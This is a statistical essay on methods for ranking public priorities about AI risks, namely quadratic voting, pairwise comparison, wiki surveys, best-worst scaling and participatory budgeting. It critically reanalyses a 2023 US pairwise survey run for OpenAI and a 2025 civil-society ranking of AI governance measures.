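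The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. In weighted voting, each token a person spent on an option counted as one vote, while in quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens spent on that option. For each method, one group had equal numbers of tokens per person. In the other group, a fifth of the people held 80% of the tokens, so each of them had 16 times as many as each of the others. If everyone divided their tokens in the same way, this minority would cast 80% of the votes under weighted voting but only half under quadratic voting, because 16 times as many tokens would give each of them only 4 times as many votes.

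Participants on average divided their tokens as follows:

| Condition | More facts | Emotions | User feedback | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 43.0% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Quadratic, unequal power | 32.7% | 30.8% | 21.9% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, equal power | 39.4% | 29.3% | 19.0% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, unequal power | 40.4% | 24.2% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

All four groups ranked the options in the same order. If each group's order had been random, all four would match about once in 14,000 experiments, so participants evidently shared an overall preference. The gaps between individual options are less certain. For example, under quadratic voting with unequal power, "more facts" led "emotions" by 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of at least 6.

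The table does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The statistically significant effects concern how people perceived the process. For example, people in the quadratic groups were less worried about unexpected outcomes, and people with equal tokens rated political equality more highly. Satisfaction was highest under quadratic voting with unequal power (4.17 out of 5) and lowest under quadratic voting with equal power (3.89).

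Sharma and colleagues also claim that people with most of the tokens influenced the outcome by narrowing the gap between user feedback and emotions. The averages in the table cannot show this, because they weight every participant's percentages equally, regardless of how many tokens each person held. The change in that gap was also smaller than its standard error under both voting methods.

The experiment did not test the further claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than one person, one vote would have, because no group used one person, one vote. The researchers also left out approval voting, because additional conditions would have required many more participants, so the experiment cannot show whether quadratic voting separates options better than approval voting does. It does show that an organiser can run a quadratic vote on the behaviour of an AI model,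 after some discussion, and that most participants will be satisfied with the process.

### From familiar policies to unfamiliar risks

None of these experiments asked people to spend credits on a list of AI risks. The best evidence comes from experiments on policies such as gun control and abortion, and it mostly concerns differences between people. For example, Cavaillé and colleagues found that credits help identify which supporters of gun control will donate to the cause. Setting priorities requires knowing which risks matter more to the group as a whole, and a method that distinguishes well between people may not distinguish well between risks. If half the participants prioritise fraud and the other half prioritise bias just as strongly, the ballots clearly distinguish the two kinds of voter, but the two risks still tie.

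The donation experiments on Mechanical Turk are closer to what an organiser needs, because they compared how the same person treated several options. However, they tested only whether each person's ballot matched that person's donations. It is still unknown whether the combined totals from quadratic voting would rank 24 risks more reliably than approval voting. A split-half check on both methods would be a simple way to find out.

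Party loyalty may also make answers about familiar policies bunch together. Cavaillé and colleagues argue that it leads many Americans to give extreme answers on divisive issues, and that a budget reveals who really cares. They suggest that an importance question may be enough for less politicised issues. If people have no party position on most AI risks, credits could have less of an advantage. However, much of the agreement about AI risks arises because people give nothing up by agreeing, whereas a budget makes them give up credits they could spend on other risks.

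Unfamiliarity is the more serious obstacle. Cavaillé and colleagues think forcing people to compare issues can help them discover what they care about, even if their opinions are not fully formed. That seems reasonable for parental leave, which most people can picture. But a person who has never heard of "competitive dynamics" between AI companies has little to go on except the name, and a limited budget may lead them to put their credits on risks they recognise. A low total for an unfamiliar risk would then reflect ignorance as much as lack of concern.

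People may also misunderstand the ballot. After a public pilot in Harlem, RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* advised treating the results of any new voting procedure as potentially unrepresentative until organisers are confident that the whole public understands it. Organisers of a vote on AI risks would have to explain both the voting method and the options. They could give a concrete example of each harm and let participants discuss them before voting, as Inclusive.AI did.

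An organiser could reasonably use credits now to explore how strongly people feel about a short, well-explained list of risks. Before claiming that credits produce a better ranking, the organiser would need a large trial that randomly assigned people to credits, approval voting or ratings with an importance question, and then let them donate real money to work on the risks. Cavaillé and colleagues had about 1,200 people per method for their donation tasks, and with that many, a gain half as large as the one they found for gun control would be only about two standard errors.

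## How pairwise choices become a ranking

Pairwise comparison presents two options at a time, whereas quadratic voting makes people weigh a whole list against a budget. The software shows a pair of risks, such as fraud and bias, and the participant picks the one that matters more. The software records the choice and shows another pair, until the participant decides to stop. Each choice takes seconds, and nobody can answer that every risk matters equally. However, different formulas for combining the choices can put different risks first.

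### Win rates and the Borda score

The simplest formula is the average win rate. For each option, the analyst works out what share of people preferred it to each of the others, then averages those shares.

In the earlier example with five people, three ranked fraud first, cyberattacks second and bias third, while two ranked cyberattacks first, bias second and fraud third. If they judged every pair according to those rankings, the results would be:

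| Risk | Against fraud | Against cyberattacks | Against bias | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Fraud | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Bias | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Borda scores of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4 give the same order. An option in position r on a list of m beats the m − r options below it, and m − r is also its number of Borda points. Dividing its average points by m − 1, the number of opponents, gives its average win rate. The two measures therefore always give the same order when everyone has judged every pair and each person's choices fit a ranking.

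### The Bradley-Terry model

Win rates can mislead when options have been compared with different alternatives. Suppose stakeholders choose weapons over fraud in 40 of 60 comparisons, and fraud over bias in 40 of 60. Privacy is compared only with weapons, the strongest option, and wins 24 of 60. Its win rate is 40%, below fraud's 50%, even though fraud won only 20 of 60 against weapons.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for this. It gives each option i a strength θᵢ, which is a positive number, and assumes that

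P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

Strengths of 4 for weapons, 2 for fraud and 1 for bias fit the results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two thirds. Privacy's strength must be about 2.7, because 2.7/(2.7 + 4) is about 40%, so the model ranks it above fraud. The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has judged. For example, it predicts that weapons would beat bias 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the time.

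With more data, no set of strengths fits perfectly, so the software looks for the set that makes the recorded choices most likely. With that set, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has come up equally often, a stronger option must therefore have more wins, so the model ranks the options in the same order as their average win rates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this holds even when the choices come from people who disagree. The paper is about chatbot training, where developers commonly use the same model to learn from people's choices between two answers.

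The model assumes that odds multiply. If weapons beat fraud by two to one and fraud beats bias by two to one, weapons must beat bias by four to one. Real choices need not follow this pattern, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that the fitted model may then fail to recover people's preferences. For the five people above, the best-fitting scores are about 1.36 for cyberattacks, 1 for fraud and 0.29 for bias. These scores predict that cyberattacks would beat fraud 58% of the time, although only two of the five people preferred cyberattacks to fraud.

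### Majority contests and cycles

Another approach decides each pair by majority vote, regardless of the margin. Fraud beats both cyberattacks and bias by three votes to two, so it wins every contest. Cyberattacks still have a higher average win rate than fraud, because that measure takes margins into account and cyberattacks beat bias by five votes to zero.

Majority contests do not always produce a winner. Suppose 100 people hold these views:

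| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Weapons | Fraud | Bias |
| 33 | Fraud | Bias | Weapons |
| 32 | Bias | Weapons | Fraud |

Weapons beat fraud by 67 to 33, fraud beats bias by 68 to 32, and bias beats weapons by 65 to 35. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Average win rates hide the cycle. They are 51% for weapons, 50.5% for fraud and 48.5% for bias, which looks like an ordinary close result, even though nearly two thirds of people prioritise bias over weapons. An organiser with enough data should therefore publish the results for the leading pairs as well as the scores.

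### Wiki surveys

*Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes a type of survey in which participants choose between pairs of ideas and can add their own, which compete with the rest once the organiser approves them. The researchers built a free website for such surveys, All Our Ideas. It has been used for more than 30,000 surveys and 69 million votes since 2010, according to Citizens Foundation's *All Our Ideas*. The Collective Intelligence Project also used pairwise choices to rank AI concerns for OpenAI.

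New York's city government ran a wiki survey in 2010 and 2011 on how to make the city greener. It started with 25 ideas. Over four months, 1,436 participants gave 31,893 responses and suggested 464 more ideas, of which the city approved 244. The highest-scoring idea, suggested by a participant, was to ban fracking for oil and gas in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. City staff told Salganik and Levy that they would have written only "protect the watershed".

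Participants contributed eight of New York's ten highest-scoring ideas, and seven of the top ten in a similar survey on education by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Salganik and Levy present this as a strength of the method. But participants had also contributed 91% of the ideas in New York's final list and 81% of the OECD's, so their share of each top ten was slightly lower than their share of the full list. Letting participants add ideas helped because it brought in many ideas of very uneven quality, including a few excellent ones. Organisers of a survey on AI risks could do the same to find harms they had overlooked.

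The 269 ideas in New York made 36,046 possible pairs, more than the number of responses, so some pairs were never compared. To fill these gaps, Salganik and Levy imagine a table with a row for each participant and a column for each idea, where each cell holds the value that the person places on the idea. They assume that participants' opinions of each idea follow a bell curve. The model estimates a person's values mainly from their own choices if they have made many, and uses more information from other people's choices if they have made few. An idea's final score is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that it would beat a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen participant.

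New York's table had about 386,000 cells, so most of its values are educated guesses. The bell curve is a reasonable assumption for an idea that people like to varying degrees, but a poor one for an idea that half love and half detest. Heavy users also supplied much of the data. If Salganik and Levy had kept only the first ten responses from each person who gave at least ten, they would have lost about three quarters of all responses.

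Wiki surveys are fairly hard to manipulate because participants cannot choose which pairs they see. If there are 136 options, each one appears in about one of every 68 pairs. But one participant in an early survey got round this by clicking "I can't decide" until his or her favourite appeared. All Our Ideas now ignores any vote cast right after a skip. It has no login, however, so one person can still take part several times.

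### How many choices a ranking needs

A list of m options contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. For 136 options, that is 9,180 pairs, and someone who makes 20 choices sees about 0.2% of them.

Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 choices. Each of the 9,180 pairs then gets about two votes, too few to show which option most people prefer. Showing that a 55% majority is real, by the usual standard of two standard errors, takes about 400 votes per pair, or nearly 3.7 million for the whole list. But each option appears in about 294 of the 20,000 choices, so its win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a leading option from an average one, though not to settle the order of the top ten. The true error is probably larger, since choices by the same person are not independent.

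Research on essay marking suggests a much smaller number. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 datasets which found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. An organiser should not use this figure for AI risks, because essays vary widely in quality and teachers largely agree on which are better, whereas people worry about many AI risks to a similar degree and disagree about the rest. A win rate based on ten choices has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

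### Letting software choose the pairs

Adaptive selection uses earlier answers to decide which pair to show next. If one risk has won almost every time and another has lost almost every time, the organiser learns little from comparing them. In simulations, Jayasinghe and colleagues recovered the true order best by choosing the pair with the least certain outcome, except when answers were extremely noisy.

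The method can make luck look like a real difference. Suppose every choice is a coin toss. An essay that happens to win its first comparison is next paired with another winner. If it wins again, its score rises further because its opponent appeared strong, even though that opponent was only lucky too. Few comparisons connect the lucky essays with the unlucky ones, so the data do little to correct the exaggerated gap.

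Researchers measure reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive selection can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found the same inflation with real English essays. The adaptive exercise gave a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays. A non-adaptive exercise gave only 0.70, yet its scores matched examiners' marks slightly better.

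The bias may also change the order of the items, according to *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024), although adaptive selection collects more information per choice. Mixing in some random pairs helps, and Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that, under their model, it makes the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. An organiser could also run the adaptive process separately on two random halves of the participants and compare the rankings, since the same lucky wins are unlikely to occur in both. All Our Ideas avoids much of the problem by favouring pairs with few votes, regardless of which item won.

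### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each screen by showing people a small set of options and asking them to pick the most and the least important. If someone shown fraud, bias, deepfakes and job losses picks fraud as most important and job losses as least, those two answers settle the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only bias and deepfakes unranked against each other.

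*Consumer Preference Heterogeneity Evaluation in Fruit and Vegetable Purchasing Decisions* uses a typical design, in which shoppers saw 12 criteria in nine sets of four, so each criterion appeared three times. A list of 24 risks would need 18 such sets. The simplest score takes the number of times people picked an option as most important, subtracts the number of times they picked it as least important, and divides the result by the number of times it appeared.

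*Trends in Organic Food Choices and Consumption* recounts that Louviere and Woodworth devised the method in 1990, and that Finn and Louviere applied it to food safety in 1992. Finn and Louviere faced much the same problem as organisers of surveys on AI risks. Polls showed that the public was very concerned about food safety, but the responsible government department could not tell from this what people wanted it to do. Finn and Louviere used a low-cost survey that required people to choose.

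*The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports a best-worst scaling survey of 2,012 US adults, conducted in March 2026 by Just Capital, which ranks American companies on their conduct. The top three priorities all concerned safety: stopping AI from harming, deceiving or manipulating people; keeping it under human control; and safeguarding personal information. People ranked the use of AI for innovation in health, education and engineering above concerns about disruption to the workforce and the environment.

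Those results differ from the ratings in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, where about eight in ten Americans gave high importance to protecting workers and only about half to promoting innovation. Forcing people to choose may explain part of the difference, and so may the wording, since medical advances are more appealing than "innovation" in general. The top item also combines three aims, and preventing "harm" covers almost every other risk on a typical list. Just Capital did not draw its sample at random, so nobody can calculate a sampling error for the ranking.

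A forced choice also hides how unsure people are. Areal and Perez (2025), in *Incorporating preference uncertainty in best worst scaling*, asked 342 Argentinian wine consumers about 16 attributes of wine and found that allowing for uncertainty could change the ranking. Most people know less about AI-assisted weapons than about wine, so it is even more important to record how sure they are in a survey of AI risks.

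### What relative scores leave out

Each pairwise comparison gives one option a win and the other a loss, so the average score is 50% whether the list contains 24 catastrophic risks or 24 minor ones. Best-worst scaling has the same limit. *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives* notes that the method's scores do not show whether anything is important in absolute terms. A risk's rank therefore does not show whether it deserves action, even if it is first or last.

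When simple voting does not separate the risks, an organiser can also ask participants to compare them in pairs. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), participants rated their concern about 18 possible ethical issues on a five-point scale, then compared all 15 pairs of six broader concepts, such as privacy and fairness. An organiser could also add a fixed reference to the list, such as spending the money on something unrelated to AI, and see which risks participants choose over it.

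Win rates also do not measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. If 100 people all rate their concern about fraud at 7.1 out of ten and bias at 7.0, fraud wins every choice between the two. If 60 people rate fraud at 9 and bias at 2, while the other 40 rate bias slightly higher than fraud, fraud wins only 60% of the choices, even though the average gap in concern is far larger.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training the chatbot on their choices makes it slightly more convenient for the majority and much less useful to the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no formula can always rank options by average benefit from pairwise choices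 alone, however many choices it has, because those choices don't record how much each one matters to the person making it.

Like an average rating, a pooled win rate can hide disagreement. A risk that half the participants put first and half put last has an average win rate of 50%, the same as a risk that everyone puts in the middle. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises an earlier project for combining all respondents' choices about which patient should receive a kidney into one set of scores, even though their preferences varied greatly.

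Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect such splits by estimating a range of values for each option instead of a single number. They used choices between chatbot answers, some based on which answer was more helpful and others on which was less harmful. In one version of their model, the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness choices and 77% for the harmlessness choices, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. A survey organiser who knows which groups participants belong to can take the easier option of publishing a separate ranking for each group.

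### How stable people's choices are

The most detailed evidence on stability also comes from decisions about kidneys. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

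On three pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Random answers would have scored about 60%, because the measure counts whichever answer a person gave more often. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, so haste does not seem to be the cause.

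Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved several trade-offs. About a thousand others started the study but dropped out or failed attention checks, and their answers may well have been less stable.

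Random changes in people's answers harm a group's ranking less than an individual's. Suppose 60% of people prefer action on fraud to action on bias, but everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. Fraud then wins 57% of the choices (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15). It still ranks above bias, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the organiser needs about twice as many choices to establish it. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, replacing 30% of answers with random ones, which reverses about 15% of them, had little effect on the ranking when the answers were otherwise moderately noisy.

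Some changes are systematic, however. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants considered fewer factors as the sessions went on. If many people simplify in the same way, the group's ranking changes too, and collecting more choices will not correct it. The later ranking deserves more weight if people changed their choices because they learned something about the risks, but the earlier one does if they had grown tired of the questions.

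## Two rankings of AI concerns: the US public in 2023 and civil society in 2025

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project used pairwise comparison to find out which AI concerns Americans would put first. Over two weeks, 1,000 people who broadly matched the US census in age, gender, income and region used the All Our Ideas platform to choose repeatedly between two endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". They could also add their own endings.

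As the exercise's "committed audience", OpenAI agreed to join a discussion with participants and respond to the results. The organisers took no money from OpenAI and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*.

The organisers wanted to know which risks to build evaluations for, meaning tests and studies of what AI models do and how they affect people. In OpenAI Forum's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), the project's co-founder Divya Siddarth explains that many other decisions depend on evaluations. People with conflicting values can also each have their own concern tested without first reaching a consensus. Her co-founder Saffron Huang hoped that a prioritised list would help direct resources to evaluations roughly in order of importance.

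The organisers wrote 92 statements about which harms matter, whom they affect, and who should measure and reduce them. Participants added another 44 that passed moderation. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements that nobody could act on, such as the claim that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL".

The moderators removed calls to stop AI, which made sense for a survey about which tests to build, but the support for a ban in Make.org's consultation showed that this opinion can be popular. They kept a statement calling for an end to regulation, although it was no more useful for designing a test. That statement came last, and the organisers cited the result as evidence that people want regulation.

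### The highest and lowest scores

These are the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring statements, in shortened form:

| Place | What participants wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | AI has controls to check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
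| 4 | AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how each part works | 63 |
| 132 | People don't get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| 133 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | AI is dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI is free to speak as it wishes, as people are | 33 |
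| 136 | AI can "run wild" without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

The organisers describe the score as a ratio of wins to losses. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.67 would mean that even the top statement lost more often than it won. That is impossible, because every win for one statement is a loss for another. Salganik and Levy give the formula that All Our Ideas actually uses:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

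A statement with 201 wins and 99 losses scores 67, so the top statement won about two thirds of its comparisons.

This formula weights every choice equally, so someone who judges 100 pairs has 100 times as much influence as someone who judges one. A few keen participants can therefore dominate the result, even when the sample matches the census. The formula also counts a win over a popular statement the same as a win over an unpopular one. Salganik and Levy's full model corrects both problems. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with the website's in the two surveys they studied, which suggests that the simple formula gets the broad order right but could put statements a few points apart in the wrong order.

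OpenAI also sent the survey to some ChatGPT users, and the organisers' report does not state whether these users' choices counted towards the scores. If they did, the results do not represent the US public.

### Whether 67 differs from 63

The report does not give the total number of choices, but earlier surveys on the same website suggest a rough figure. Participants averaged about 22 choices each in New York's survey and 17 in the OECD's. At those rates, 1,000 people would make between 17,000 and 22,000 choices, and each of the 136 statements would appear about 250 to 330 times.

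With 300 appearances, a score of 65 has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.9. The top statement's four-point lead over the fifth is therefore about one standard error. For the lead to reach two standard errors, each statement would have needed about 1,140 appearances, or 77 choices per participant.

Larger gaps are more reliable. The top statement is about six standard errors above the average score of 50, and the bottom statement is more than three standard errors below the next lowest. The survey therefore identified a leading group and a clear last place, but not the order of the top five.

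Some statements were similar enough that comparing their positions gives a rough check on the ranking. A statement about stopping the spread of misinformation came 8th, while one about disinformation came 35th. Disinformation is deliberate and misinformation need not be, but a developer would probably build much the same test for both. Two statements about assessing harms after release came 22nd and 33rd. A single statement's rank is therefore a poor guide to how much people care about the concern behind it.

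The statement in 133rd place also seems to be missing the word "not". If participants saw it as the report prints it, the low score means they disliked chatbots that flatter their users. The same score would be evidence that they were relatively unconcerned about flattery if the version they saw included "not".

### Broad statements and specific risks

Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements but only 32% of the full list. If authorship made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance of this happening. Participants' ideas had no such advantage in New York's and the OECD's surveys.

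The winning statements were either very broad or combined several claims. The third, for example, combines fact-checking, detecting hate speech and violence, and refusing harmful questions, and someone might choose it for any one of these. The fourth includes almost every possible harm, so people who choose it over a statement about scams don't necessarily care less about scams. OECD staff noticed something similar in their own survey and told Salganik and Levy that the top priorities were "couched in the language of principles".

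The organisers grouped the statements into 15 categories, placing some in more than one, and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance came first. Misuse, which includes scams, hacking, weapons and disinformation, came fourth and was the highest-ranked category of risk. Models' performance and truthfulness came next, then risks from advanced AI, such as systems "taking over". Social and economic effects, including job losses, came ninth. The fear of heavy-handed regulation came last.

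The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. The averages for each topic are more reliable than the scores for individual statements, especially for governance, which had 32 statements. But governance is a way of dealing with risks, so the two are not really alternatives. A participant may prefer independent oversight to a promise to prevent scams because they think oversight is the best way to prevent scams.

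The organisers also found that people want regulation and "categorically reject the 'Wild West'". The two lowest scores support this, but the third-lowest went to a statement calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons. Participants apparently preferred something between no regulation and nuclear-style controls, a range that includes most positions in the political debate. The nuclear statement may also have lost votes because it was a general opinion that did not complete the sentence.

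Another finding, that people want to avoid overreliance on technology they do not understand, rests largely on the top-ranked statement, whose first half is about understanding. The category closest to overreliance, AI's effects on abilities such as critical thinking, ranked only 12th.

The discussion with OpenAI provided better support. One participant said she could see herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT, and compared it to GPS, which has made people less likely to memorise routes. However, only six people took part, all volunteers whom the organisers had interviewed first. The report recommends testing how often people accept false information from a model compared with the same information from a person. The test would be useful, but the survey does not show that the public wanted it more than tests for misuse.

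### OpenAI's response

The report made six recommendations: monitor AI after release, develop evaluations for overreliance, show that companies enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology better, and create more ways for the public to contribute. Only the second directly answered the original question of which evaluations to build. The organisers acknowledged that the top concerns mostly went beyond the scope of evaluations.

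In its response, printed in the report, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation". It also mentioned existing work, including grants to ten teams experimenting with public input and a network of outside experts who test its models for dangerous behaviour. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but it did not promise a specific test, deadline or budget, and Democracy Technologies also notes that the response outlines no specific steps.

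OpenAI had promised only to take part, consider the results and respond, and it did. At the OpenAI Forum event, its policy researcher Lama Ahmad had said the company wanted to act on public input slowly, because changes to training could have unintended consequences for many people. She acknowledged that this might make the process seem less legitimate. OpenAI did change its Model Spec after its 2025 survey, probably in part because that survey asked about behaviour covered by a document the company could edit.

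Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) describes the result as a "usable, ranked list of risks". *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the survey platform, calls the ranking "defensible". Those descriptions fit the order of the risk categories reasonably well, but not the top five statements, which are too broad or too mixed for a developer to decide from them which test to build first.

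The ranking may also be out of date, since far more people have used chatbots since June 2023. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the funded teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes day to day.

### How civil society ranked ten measures

The American survey found broad support for governance but did not show which kind people wanted most. Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025), in *10 AI Governance Priorities*, put that question to civil society organisations. After the Make.org consultation, 61 people at a side event of the Paris summit proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers turned these proposals into 15 priorities, then merged them into ten to make voting easier. In February 2025, 44 organisations ranked them anonymously:

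| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding "red lines" that prohibit certain AI systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits, with penalties for breaking safety commitments | 6.52 |
| Plans for responding to AI crises | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society, including in the Global South | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
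| Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| Investment in "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on down to one point for tenth, which is one point more than the Borda score for each place. The points on a complete ballot total 55, so the ten averages would also total 55 if every organisation had ranked all ten measures. They total only 48.8, so some organisations must have left measures unranked.

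The shortfall is about 272 points across the 44 ballots. A ballot that ranks only one measure is 45 points short, so at least seven organisations must have submitted incomplete rankings. If each incomplete ballot ranked only three measures, leaving it 28 points short, about ten of them would explain the shortfall.

An unranked measure gets zero points, one fewer than a measure ranked last. An organisation that ranks only three measures may think the other seven are equally good, and sharing the remaining points equally would give each of those seven 4 points. The missing points average about 0.6 per measure, which is larger than seven of the nine gaps between neighbours in the table. Parts of the order could therefore change if everyone ranked all ten.

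With 44 ballots, the difference between two average scores has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. Red lines scored 0.73 points higher than audits, only a little more than one standard error, and no two measures next to each other in the ranking are two standard errors apart. But red lines scored 4.09 points higher than summits, nearly seven standard errors. The organisations were volunteers reached through professional networks, so the result may not apply to civil society as a whole.

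### Why an average position is not consensus

Jeanmaire and colleagues interpret higher scores as stronger consensus, but a score at either end of the scale can reflect unanimity. A measure scores ten only if every organisation ranks it first and, on complete ballots, scores one only if every organisation ranks it last.

Scores between these extremes can result from very different opinions. Red lines would score 7.25 if 11 organisations ranked them third and 33 ranked them fourth, which would be close agreement, but also if 30 ranked them first, one fifth and 13 last. A policymaker would want to know about the 13 that ranked them last before calling red lines a consensus position. Measuring consensus therefore requires knowing how widely the individual rankings vary.

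The spread of the ten averages gives some idea of how much the organisations agree overall. If every organisation submitted the same complete ranking, the averages would be 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and their squared distances from the mean would add up to 82.5. If the organisations' preferences cancelled out completely, every average would be 5.5 and the sum would be zero. For the published scores, the sum is 16.3, or about 20% of the maximum.

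That share is known as Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings. A value of 0.20 implies an average correlation of only about 0.18 between two organisations' rankings. These figures are approximate because of the incomplete ballots. Random rankings from 44 organisations would give a W of about 0.02, so the organisations did share some priorities. But their agreement was far weaker than the "overwhelming consensus" on binding measures that Jeanmaire and colleagues describe.

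### What the rankings added to approval

The civil society ranking showed differences that the earlier consultation had not. The five priority areas from the Paris consultation included environmental sustainability and AI applications in the public interest. On the 2025 list, the measure closest to sustainability ranked ninth and the one closest to public-interest applications ranked eighth. A government that can take on only three measures therefore has some reason to leave these until later. However, members of the public might have ranked them higher than these organisations did, and the sustainability measure also covered equity and labour, so its rank does not reflect views on sustainability alone.

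The American pairwise survey was most useful for comparing categories of risk. Approval voting would probably also have put the "run wild" statement near the bottom, since people readily disagree with proposals they dislike. It would have been less likely to separate misuse from social and economic effects, because most people support dealing with both. The pairwise survey suggests that many people would deal with misuse first, although its social and economic category also included inequality, democracy and the environment.

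The civil society ranking is easier for a legislator to use because it names policies such as audits and whistleblower protection. The American survey had the advantage that a company had promised to respond to it, which no government or company had done for the 2025 ranking.

Red lines were the top-ranked measure in 2025, but the ranking does not show what each organisation wants to prohibit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Jeanmaire and colleagues quote, argues that red lines must cover both unacceptable uses of AI by people and unacceptable behaviour by AI systems. One organisation might have ranked red lines first to ban certain kinds of surveillance, and another to ban systems that can copy themselves. Before drafting a law, a government would have to ask the organisations which systems they want to prohibit.

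## Participatory budgeting: choosing under a cost limit

Participatory budgeting gives each option a price and limits total spending, so participants have to consider cost, which the civil society organisations that ranked red lines above audits did not have to do. Because each option needs a price, participants choose among actions, such as a project to test whether a model helps scammers, instead of risks, such as fraud.

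Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the late 1980s. Rey and Maly (2023) describe the usual steps in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*: residents propose projects, the organisers shortlist the feasible ones and estimate their costs, residents vote, and the city reports on the winners' progress. Aziz and Shah (2020) report in *Participatory Budgeting* that more than 1,500 municipalities have used the method and that Paris and Madrid each spend at least $100 million a year through it.

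Prices can change what even one person would choose. Suppose a fund has $300,000 to spend on AI safety. An audit of hiring software costs $300,000, a test for scam messages costs $200,000 and a hotline for reporting incidents costs $100,000. A participant values them at 9, 7 and 4. The audit is worth the most, but the other two together cost the same and are worth 11. This participant could fill in six kinds of ballot as follows:

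| Ballot | This participant's answer |
|---|---|
| k-approval, with one mark | Audit |
| Knapsack: any set that fits the budget | Scam test and hotline |
| Ranking by value | Audit, scam test, hotline |
| Ranking by value for money | Hotline, scam test, audit |
| Distributing 100 points | Audit 45, scam test 35, hotline 20 |
| Threshold approval: every project worth more than 10 points | All three |

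The two rankings are in opposite orders. Ranking by value for money means judging value divided by cost, which is harder than judging value alone, but people can do it before anyone knows the budget. A knapsack ballot requires a known budget and, in practice, a screen that keeps a running total.

Points record how strongly someone supports each project, but a tactical voter may put them all on one, as with credits when each extra vote uses the same number of them. The Swiss city of Aarau limited this in 2023 by requiring people to spread ten points over at least three projects. In a test with only 27 students, Wellings found that participants rated points 7.6 out of ten for expressing their preferences and ranking 6.1. Wellings reports this difference as significant, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

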